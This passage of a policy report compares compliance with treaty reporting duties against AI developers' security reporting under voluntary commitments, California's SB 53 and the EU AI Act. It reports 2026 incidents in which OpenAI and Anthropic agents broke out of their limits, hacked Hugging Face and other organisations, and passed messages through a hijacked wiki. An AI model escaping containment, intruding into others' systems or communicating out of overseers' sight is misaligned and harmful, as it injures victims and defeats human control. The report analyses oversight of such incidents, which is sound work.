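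In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally mean to keep their agreements. They concede that nobody can prove this or its opposite, and adopt it because it helps people who want to improve compliance. They also find it plausible, because officials have little time to reconsider every obligation and so tend to follow the rule they already have. In addition, states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and no treaty can bind a state without its consent. In their view, a treaty can work well enough without strict compliance, as long as compliance stays at a level its members find acceptable.

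*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) calls this the "managerial" school and disagrees with it. In the paper's summary, the school attributes non-compliance to unclear treaties, states' limited capacity, and social or economic changes that governments cannot control. It recommends better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. It distrusts punishment, which is costly, hard to aim at the offender alone, and available mostly to great powers.

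Downs and his co-authors accept that compliance is generally good but think the managerial school misreads the reason. States may comply because they sign treaties that ask for little they would not have done anyway. The article illustrates this with a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district still make few mistakes at concerts after losing 75 per cent of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. The article defines a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and argues that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

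A model of a trade agreement illustrates this. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut them by 5 per cent, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to stop either from cheating. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the general argument does not rely on them. Enforcement also does not have to be written into the treaty. Dai, another scholar of treaty compliance, notes that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some American–Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions.

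### How well the theories fit the six regimes

If the managerial view is right, the parties that fail to report should be mainly poor, small or new, and they should eventually report as their governments learn what to do. Much of the record fits this view. Of the 23 parties that had never sent an annual report under the Arms Trade Treaty, 17 were least developed countries or small islands. Most governments that submit a first report under the Biological Weapons Convention keep reporting, as one would expect if officials follow routines. First reports on resolution 1540 kept arriving for two decades.

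The enforcement view predicts that states will report more when they benefit from it or when failing to report has consequences. States with mines left to clear, which have the most to gain from reporting, reported much more often than the other parties. Governments also declare their chemical industry, which inspectors visit, much more reliably than their protective programmes.

But writing a report is a shallow duty for most governments. Downs's argument implies that they should mostly do it without any threat of punishment, so the mine treaty's 48 per cent submission rate fits the theory poorly. A government that gains nothing from a report may skip it even if it takes only a few days to write, but a theory that allows for this can explain almost any submission rate.

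The enforcement view better explains false reports. Most governments lose very little by telling the truth, but an honest Soviet declaration would have exposed an illegal weapons programme. Reports are therefore least trustworthy where accuracy matters most, and training or clearer forms will not change that.

Neither theory easily explains why France is late with its arms trade reports or why the Netherlands sent nothing on chemical protection in 2025, since both have the staff and little obvious reason for secrecy. The most likely explanation is that the reports are a low priority, because no minister asks for them and nobody important complains when they are missing. The managerial argument from consent also fits the evidence poorly. The Security Council imposed both the North Korea sanctions and resolution 1540 without asking most governments, yet the North Korea sanctions have the lowest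 eventual reporting rate in the table and resolution 1540 has the highest.

### What governments say about their difficulties

The Stimson Center sorts the difficulties that governments have with reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty into four groups, including poor understanding of the duty and lack of capacity. Some officials do not understand the duty and may be unsure of the deadline, whether to count authorised or actual transfers, or whether they need to send a nil report. Some governments lack capacity because they have appointed nobody to report, have appointed someone with too many other deadlines, or have lost that person and their knowledge of the treaty.

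Bureaucracy can stop a report even when a state has the staff to write it. Customs, the defence ministry and private companies may each hold part of the data, and agencies may not share their databases. The last group of causes is political: lack of interest, slow clearance, secrecy laws, armed conflict, and sometimes a deliberate decision not to report. For instance, a government may not want to reveal how basic its export controls are.

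Most of this supports the managerial view, and the Stimson Center concludes that a lack of resources and capacity is behind many of the problems. The list is plausible, but there is very little evidence from governments that do not report. During 2024 and early 2025, Stimson researchers sent these governments a short questionnaire to ask which ministry was responsible, why the government had not reported, when it expected to, and what help it would like. Only two governments returned it, which is too few to explain why 48 of the 113 parties that owed annual reports had at least one outstanding in August 2025.

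An earlier Stimson study, *Taking Stock of ATT Reporting Trends and Challenges* (Stohl, Fletcher and Yousif, 2022), had more evidence, from a survey of 35 states and interviews with some of them. But governments that answer such a survey are probably better than average at paperwork. Officials may also find it easier to tell a researcher that they are short of staff than that their government doesn't care. The interviews by Shearer and colleagues on the Biological Weapons Convention had the same limitation.

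### Who reports on torture

Statistical work avoids this problem because it also covers governments that don't answer questions. The best of it concerns human rights. Creamer and Simmons ran a logistic regression on 364 reports due under the Convention against Torture to see which government characteristics predicted submission. The table shows their coefficients as changes in the odds. If a government has an even chance of reporting, tripling its odds raises that chance to 75 per cent.

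| Characteristic | Odds of submitting a report |
|---|---|
| Has a national human rights institution | 2.9 to 3.6 times as high |
| Lets individuals complain to the treaty's committee | 4.0 to 4.8 times as high |
| Reporting rate in its region is ten points higher | About 1.8 times as high |
| Is a newly established democracy | About 60% lower |
| Income per person | No detectable effect |
| How common torture is | No detectable effect |
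| Number of human rights treaties joined | No detectable effect |

The result for income is a problem for the simplest version of the capacity argument. A national human rights institution is a standing public body whose job includes contributing to these reports, which suggests that having someone assigned to report matters more than a country's wealth. This is not proof, because governments that care about human rights are more likely to create such an institution, as Creamer and Simmons acknowledge.

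The study interprets the regional result as imitation, with governments reporting because their neighbours do. But neighbours also share other influences, such as UN outreach campaigns, that could produce the same pattern. The study found no corresponding effect for the reporting rate across all parties, but it could hardly have detected one, because that rate is the same for every state in a given year and the regression already controls for the year. The standard error is about a hundred times the coefficient, so the result is not evidence for or against an effect.

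Governments that often used torture were as likely to report as those that did not, so a high submission rate is not evidence of good conduct. Candour varied more with the type of government. Creamer and Simmons scored reports for openness, and the average was 3.3 out of 6. Democracies were more candid. In their later article, Creamer and Simmons describe autocracies as often reporting but whitewashing. New democracies reported less often than others, but were exceptionally candid when they did.

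Scores also rose with each successive report from a country. Governments may have been learning from the committee, but the least willing ones also stopped reporting, which would raise the average even without any learning.

### Whether reporting improves conduct

In their later article, Creamer and Simmons tested whether reporting reduces torture, using data on 154 parties from 1988 to 2014. They measured conduct with a score that combines evidence of torture, killings, disappearances and other abuses. Governments that report may differ from those that do not, so Creamer and Simmons first estimated how likely each state was to go through a review in each year, given its wealth, institutions, values and past reporting. To make reporting and non-reporting states more comparable, they then gave extra weight to states whose history was unlikely by that estimate, such as a government that reported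 when it was not expected to.

A single review had a barely detectable effect. But each additional review in a country's history was associated with a score 0.235 standard deviations higher two years later, a substantial effect for a procedure that many critics dismiss as a formality. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president purged the military and police leadership.

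The result is not very robust, however. If states that went through reviews were already better than the others by about 0.1 standard deviations, in ways the study could not measure, the effect would no longer be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A hidden difference of that size is plausible. The finding is suggestive, and it is better evidence than any comparable finding on security reports.

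The study also measured more than self-reporting. Ten independent experts question the government's representatives about each report and publish recommendations, and campaigners submit rival "shadow" reports. Among the six security regimes, only the Mine Ban Convention has anything similar.

*The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) names four ways reporting can improve conduct: officials absorb the treaty's values, they learn and build capacity, domestic groups mobilise, and the law develops. The experience of officials who compile biological reports suggests that learning is probably the most applicable to security. Mobilisation applies least, because many security reports are private and few voters follow export licensing.

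Candid reports are also riskier in security than on a subject like prison overcrowding, because they can reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. For example, a government that admits its main port cannot detect nuclear material is helping smugglers choose a route. A security regime that wants candid reports may therefore have to keep parts of them confidential. If it does, it will need someone other than the public to read those parts and put pressure on governments.

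### Reporting fatigue

Many officials blame missing reports on reporting fatigue, meaning that states report less as forms and deadlines multiply. A familiar example is counter-terrorism reporting under Resolution 1373, which the Security Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution called upon all states to report within 90 days on their measures against terrorism, and every UN member eventually sent a first report. The committee in charge replied with questions and requests for further reports, and governments came to complain of fatigue. But the first reports were due in large part to political pressure in the months after the attacks, so interest would probably have faded even if the committee had asked for less.

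Under the UN's 2001 Programme of Action against the illicit trade in small arms, governments have a political commitment to report every two years. *Declines in National Reporting Reveal Failure of U.N.’s Programme of Action* (Bromund, 2015) counts 165 reports in 2005–06, then 147, 118, 96 and finally 79 in 2013–14, a fall of 52 per cent in eight years.

Some of the fall may be due to how and when the reports were counted. Bromund, an opponent of the programme, counted reports rather than states, and notes that some governments reported every year. A government that switched to reporting every two years would lower the total without missing a required report. Late reports may also have raised the last figure after he wrote. But a drop this large probably includes many governments that stopped reporting.

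Each form took little work, because it was short, consisted mostly of tick-boxes, and could be filed electronically. The added work of reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty can't have caused the decline either, because the first of those reports were not due until it was well under way. Boredom seems at least as likely an explanation as overwork. The contents of some reports were also doubtful. Bromund points out that Somalia and South Sudan counted as having reported in 2014, when both were at war, and he questions whether their reports had any relation to what was happening there.

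He also used these figures to predict reporting problems under the Arms Trade Treaty. Of the 69 states that had ratified it by May 2015, only 45 (65 per cent) had sent a small-arms report in the previous two years. The treaty's early reporting rate has since settled slightly lower, at 54 to 64 per cent. How reliably a government files one report seems to be a fair guide to how reliably it will file another, even when the second is compulsory.

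A better test of fatigue is whether governments with more duties report less. In the torture study, governments that had joined more human rights treaties were slightly less likely to report, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Creamer and Simmons expected these committed governments to report more, and they take the fact that they didn't as consistent with fatigue, but it is equally consistent with no fatigue. The falling number of reports on successive, overlapping North Korea resolutions is better evidence of fatigue. The evidence against it is that reports under the biological convention have grown for a decade while governments were taking on new duties elsewhere.

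### What might bring in more and better reports

Reminders take little effort and seem to help when governments are merely late. Many overdue reports on resolution 1540 came in early on, while the committee's chair was chasing them, but the last eight governments still have not reported despite reminders. The Stimson Center recommends writing to each government individually, and to several officials in the capital and at the UN. This is sensible because the one official who knows about the treaty may have left. None of these regimes has published a proper trial of reminders. A regime could run one by sending early reminders to a random half of its members and comparing the two halves' reporting.

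Templates have a mixed record. Small-arms reporting declined even though the form was easy to fill in, and most governments have not adopted the Biological Weapons Convention's electronic platform. Letting one report serve two purposes has worked better. For example, governments can tick a box on their Arms Trade Treaty report to have it also count as their report to the UN Register of Conventional Arms.

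The evidence for paid assistance is encouraging but weak. The strongest evidence is the recent rise in first biological reports, which followed years of training for governments that requested it. The Stimson Center suggests using the Arms Trade Treaty's trust fund to help governments complete their reports. The torture study gives some reason to spend the money on a permanent office with written procedures rather than on workshops, because a workshop trains one official, who may soon change jobs.

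Nil reports, in which a state declares that it has nothing to report, mainly improve measurement. Without them, the table's eventual rate for the chemical industry can only be an estimate. Requiring them would show which states had failed to report. There is no good evidence that the requirement also brings in more substantive reports, and because nil reports are easy to file, they could make overall reporting look better than it is. The UN Register's "rolling" nil return saves work but may remain in effect after the facts have changed.

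Naming the governments that failed to report achieved little under the North Korea sanctions because there were too many of them. If Creamer and Simmons are right that governments imitate their neighbours, showing a government how it compares with its neighbours may work better than listing it among a hundred others around the world. Nobody seems to have tested this. The Stimson Center wants the Arms Trade Treaty's website to show which governments have updated their reports, which would embarrass the smaller group that hasn't.

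The enforcement view favours tying benefits to reports, and the best evidence for this remedy comes from the states still clearing mines. But benefits there are only loosely tied to reports, since a government can ask for more time to clear its mines without having sent its annual report. Requiring the report for an extension would be a stronger incentive, though it could punish people who live near the mines for their government's failings. It would also make sense to offer the poorest states help with the report before withholding anything.

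Domestic regulators also encourage reporting by punishing violators less severely if they report themselves. As Creamer and Simmons note, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has closed many such cases without sanctions. This incentive works only if violators expect worse treatment when someone else discovers the violation. The regulator therefore needs the power to punish and some chance of discovering violations on its own, but in most of the six regimes the body that receives the reports has neither.

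## Reports on AI security that companies already make

Companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, already report on their own security, some because they promised to and some because a law requires it. Few of these duties have existed long enough to have a compliance record comparable to the treaties'. The most revealing test so far came in the European Union in 2026. After AI systems belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission. The Commission judged the documents insufficient and used its new powers to demand more.

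### What a security report would contain

A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A security report would therefore start with how many employees can access the weights, through which machines, and with whose approval. It would also have to cover outside firms, since many developers rent their data centres.

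The report would then describe the defences against outsiders, such as criminal hackers and foreign intelligence services, and against insiders, such as an employee bribed by a rival. It would state who had tested those defences and what they found. Finally, it would list incidents, with the dates when each one happened, when the company noticed it, and when the company told someone.

A company could cover all of these subjects and still say almost nothing. The answers below are invented.

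| Subject | Vague answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Access is strictly limited | 40 employees can read the weights, and two must approve any copy |
| Outsiders | Protections are industry-leading | All copies are in three data centres, named in a confidential annex |
| Insiders | Staff are vetted | Everyone with access has passed a background check in the past two years |
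| Tests | We test our systems regularly | An outside team tried for six weeks to take the weights, and we have fixed nine of the 11 weaknesses it found |
| Incidents | There were no significant incidents | An intruder read internal files on 3 May, and we noticed on 9 May |

A former employee or an auditor could contradict a company's report only where its answers are specific. Specific answers would also help a thief, so a company has a good reason to give them to a regulator in confidence and publish only a summary. But a company with poor security could give the same reason to avoid publishing its answers.

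Companies have sometimes been fairly specific in public. When Anthropic strengthened its protection of model weights in May 2025, it said it used more than 100 security controls and described several. It also said the measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, and outsiders learn more from an admission like this than from a long list of controls.

### RAND's five levels

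A common scale would make such reports easier to compare. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known one. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand, and proposes protective measures for each. It also identifies 38 distinct ways of stealing weights.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
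|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

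A company's level is an expert judgement. An outside team can imitate the attackers at the lower levels, but nobody will spend a billion dollars to test whether a company has reached level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cautiously describes a level 5 system as one that "could plausibly thwart" the operations in question, and sets out a first version of detailed requirements for that level. Without agreed requirements, two companies with the same defences could honestly claim different levels, a problem that resolution 1540 shares.

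Developers have to protect research secrets as well as weights, such as a technique that makes training cheaper. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to these secrets, identifying 44 ways to steal them and proposing five matching security levels. These secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in a short conversation.

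Companies do not publish where they stand on RAND's scale, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, a research non-profit. Some have used the scale to set targets. Google DeepMind, for example, drew on it when recommending how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Readers can learn from such targets what a company thinks it should do, but they still have to guess whether it has done it.

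### The duties in order of force

| Duty | Force | What it covers on security | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Protection of unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders | Safety framework by February 2025 | None |
| Hiroshima Process reports | Voluntary | A section on risk management and information security | First round in April 2025, then updates | None |
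| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, with an outside auditor | Signed in September 2026 | None |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Protection of unreleased weights | Framework reviewed yearly; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
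| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Security of the model and the buildings and machines that hold it | Incidents "without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

(Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure. Like the RAISE Act, it is too new to have a record.)

### Voluntary promises

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to invest in safeguards against hackers and insiders, but a company could keep that promise without publishing a separate account of its security.

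Twelve of the 20 companies (60 per cent) had published a framework by late 2025, most of them by about the deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published only a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the final version had not appeared, and xAI published it in August.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A hypothetical company that combined the best parts of every framework would have scored only 52 per cent, so the low scores partly reflect how demanding the criteria are. The criteria also cover risk management in general, so a company could score badly while protecting its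 model weights well.

No official body was responsible for receiving the frameworks. Governments had made the Paris meeting the deadline for them, but then changed the meeting's subject. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that some people who had followed the Seoul process regretted that the Paris programme gave companies no clear opportunity to follow up on their commitments.

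The Hiroshima Process reports do have a recipient, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire on how companies follow it. One of its seven sections covers risk management and information security. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them.

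The 20 reports don't give a submission rate, because companies aren't required to report, and some of the 20 came from companies that don't train frontier models. A useful count would cover the developers whose model weights would be dangerous if stolen or leaked, and show how many of them had answered the security questions in detail.

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord could be more informative than the Seoul commitments because an auditor can ask to see evidence, but that depends on who chooses the auditor and who can read the findings. If the auditor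 reports only to the company's board, the government and the public will not learn what the audit found.

### The American order that lapsed

The most direct legal duty to report on the protection of model weights came from the United States and lasted less than 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training the largest models. Companies had to report who held the weights, what physical and electronic measures protected them, how the training process was secured, and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

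In January 2024 the White House said that the department had begun using this power. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never took effect, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many companies reported, or how punctually and fully they did so. The treaties' reporting duties have survived many changes of government, but this kind of duty is fragile because a new president can end it alone.

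### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has imposed some similar duties since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it prevents outsiders and its own staff from altering or taking unreleased model weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

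The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. California's attorney general can sue over a false statement, but may never learn that it was false because nobody inspects the companies.

SB 53 leaves a large gap in the reporting of model theft. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody had been hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under that provision.

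Outsiders can read the published frameworks, and in February 2026 the Midas Project used one to accuse OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public and fairly specific. The quarterly summaries and incident reports are confidential, and the state is not due to publish its first combined, anonymised account of incidents before January 2027, so nobody outside the office can yet judge how well companies report them.

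New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act places its strictest rules on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Under Article 55, their developers must assess and reduce the risks, adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These duties took effect in August 2025. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by demanding documents, obtaining access to models,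 ordering corrections and imposing fines.

A voluntary code of practice explains how a developer can comply. Companies that sign it write a security goal stating which attackers they mean to stop, and they send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The code interprets "without undue delay" to mean that a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. Unlike California's law, the code makes theft reportable even if nobody is injured.

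Bruun and colleagues report that most large Western developers had signed the EU's code of practice by January 2026. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and no Chinese company had signed. Companies that refuse are still bound by the AI Act, but they have no agreed format for their reports to the AI Office. Since the reports go to the AI Office, outsiders cannot count how many arrive on time.

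The law gives the Commission much stronger powers than the treaty bodies have, but the Commission still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter, three civil society groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others argue that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing use and test results. In 2026 about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is far more than the four posts in the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, but these developers change their models much faster than governments change their laboratories.

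### Incident notices and the delays of 2026

Periodic reports have a due date, so everyone can see when one is missing. An incident notice is due only if an incident has happened, so the submission rate for notices can be calculated only from incidents that somebody has discovered.

In 2026, AI agents (models that can act on their own using software tools) broke out of their intended limits at several companies. The table gives exact dates where known and the latest possible dates otherwise.

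| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Public | Came out through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Break-in 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July | The victim, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents at US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
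| Meta | By 26 August | Unclear | By 26 August | Unclear |
| Google | By 9 October | Unclear | By 9 October | Unclear |

(The dates for the US government sites and the training run come from the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, mentions Meta's incident. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, referred to Google's, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.)

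The best-documented case is an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and says that OpenAI failed to notice it for days. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's own discovery to 20 July. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

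OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to find out what had happened, and about a day more to tell the public. It would have met a deadline of 15 days, five days or 72 hours, because each of those periods starts when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. A company whose poor monitoring delays discovery can therefore still report on time. A report that gave the date of the event as well as the date of discovery would at least show the delay, and a regulator could then ask why the company took so long to notice.

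The details came more slowly than the admission. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, and that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post and promised more. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. Until then, most of what outsiders knew about OpenAI's side came from OpenAI itself, and DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, complained about this. Some of that delay is reasonable, because a company that publishes within a day can't know everything that went wrong.

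Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the public learned of it between three and four months later. Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's. The victims had not exposed the incident, which suggests that the company was being open, but also that no one had been watching its tests very closely.

On 31 July, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In OpenAI's case they presumably meant before its role became public, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in two weeks earlier. If so, OpenAI notified the Commission within about a day of its discovery. Fear of a fine does not explain the speed, because the Commission could not yet impose fines, although everyone knew that its powers would begin within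 days.

OpenAI's record is less clear in a different case. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI has since filed an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the report came "without undue delay". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

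### The Commission's demands for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month of getting them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak both reported the first binding requests on 26 August, so the 29 August date in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* seems too late. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models already on the market, and the other covered copyright and training data.

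In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the security questions and about 20 companies had received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Those figures roughly match the total of more than 30 that the Commission announced on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mondaq instead reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not identify, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

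Companies can be penalized for answering these requests falsely, unlike governments that send false reports under the treaties. In each request, the Commission sets a deadline and warns that it can fine the company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum for one violation of California's law is $1 million.

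OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient before it sent its requests. One subject was whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. What the companies left out is not public, so they may have been evasive, or they may have answered different questions from the ones the AI Office had in mind. Either way, the Commission could insist on a fuller answer, which the committee that receives reports on resolution 1540 cannot do.

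The Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. By then each company had received two requests, and the Commission got their replies on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, published by the French technology site KultureGeek, which is the only source for that date. It is not publicly known whether the companies met the deadlines, how full their answers were, or how the other recipients of the security questions responded.

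The Commission had not opened a formal investigation into the two companies in October, when Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described it as already investigating them. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had fined nobody and would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

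Any formal case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, and these agents escaped during tests. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

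This matters for security reports too, because the weights a thief would most want are often those of a model the developer has not released. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could have strong powers over released models but much weaker ones over unreleased models. California's law explicitly covers unreleased weights, though its fines are small.

The Commission has begun to rely less on the companies' answers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, which took effect on 10 August, that sets out how companies must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. These powers are better suited to testing what a model does than to finding out who can copy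 its weights. Checking that would require examining the company's data centres, access logs and staff procedures.

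## Would states follow a mandatory duty to report on AI security?

Existing reporting duties on AI security fall on companies. A duty on states would require each government to tell other governments, or an international body, how it ensures that developers on its territory protect their models against theft and sabotage. The governments that matter most are better equipped to report than most of the states that fail to report in the six regimes, but they also have more to hide.

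### Proposals in which states report on AI

Researchers have worked out several ways for states to report on AI to one another, and most of them expect inspectors to check the reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how two rival governments could test each other's claims. A government would declare its AI chips and data centres. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The government would also keep a record of the work its chips had done, and a verifier would rerun part of it in a data centre both sides trusted.

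The verifier could then use simple arithmetic to rule out a secret training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can work for 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier has accounted for 7 million of those chip-hours, only 200,000 are left, too few for a forbidden run that needs 5 million. But 25 such data centres could together supply the 5 million, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites too. Inspections could begin at once if governments allowed them, while most of the other methods need years of research.

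*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them. States could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. They could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort, using special hardware in the data centres and a jointly checked facility that can run tests without revealing secrets. The main political obstacle is that the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure. This problem is worse for reports about security, because a state would have to describe its defences to prove that it has them.

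Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a halt to the most advanced AI development. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². To locate AI chips, it would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, so a state that left a data centre out of its report would have to hide it from all of these too. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

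These three proposals mainly concern chips and computing. The "conditional AI safety treaty" that Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025 comes closer to a security report, because it would require audits of developers' models and information security, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has explored a looser approach, confidence-building measures for AI, in which states would share information to reduce suspicion.

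A duty modelled on resolution 1540 would be much less ambitious than a system of inspections. It would require every state to have laws against the theft of model weights and to report on those laws. It would need no new technology, so it could start years earlier than inspections, but it would have the same weaknesses as the 1540 reports.

### What the United States and China have agreed

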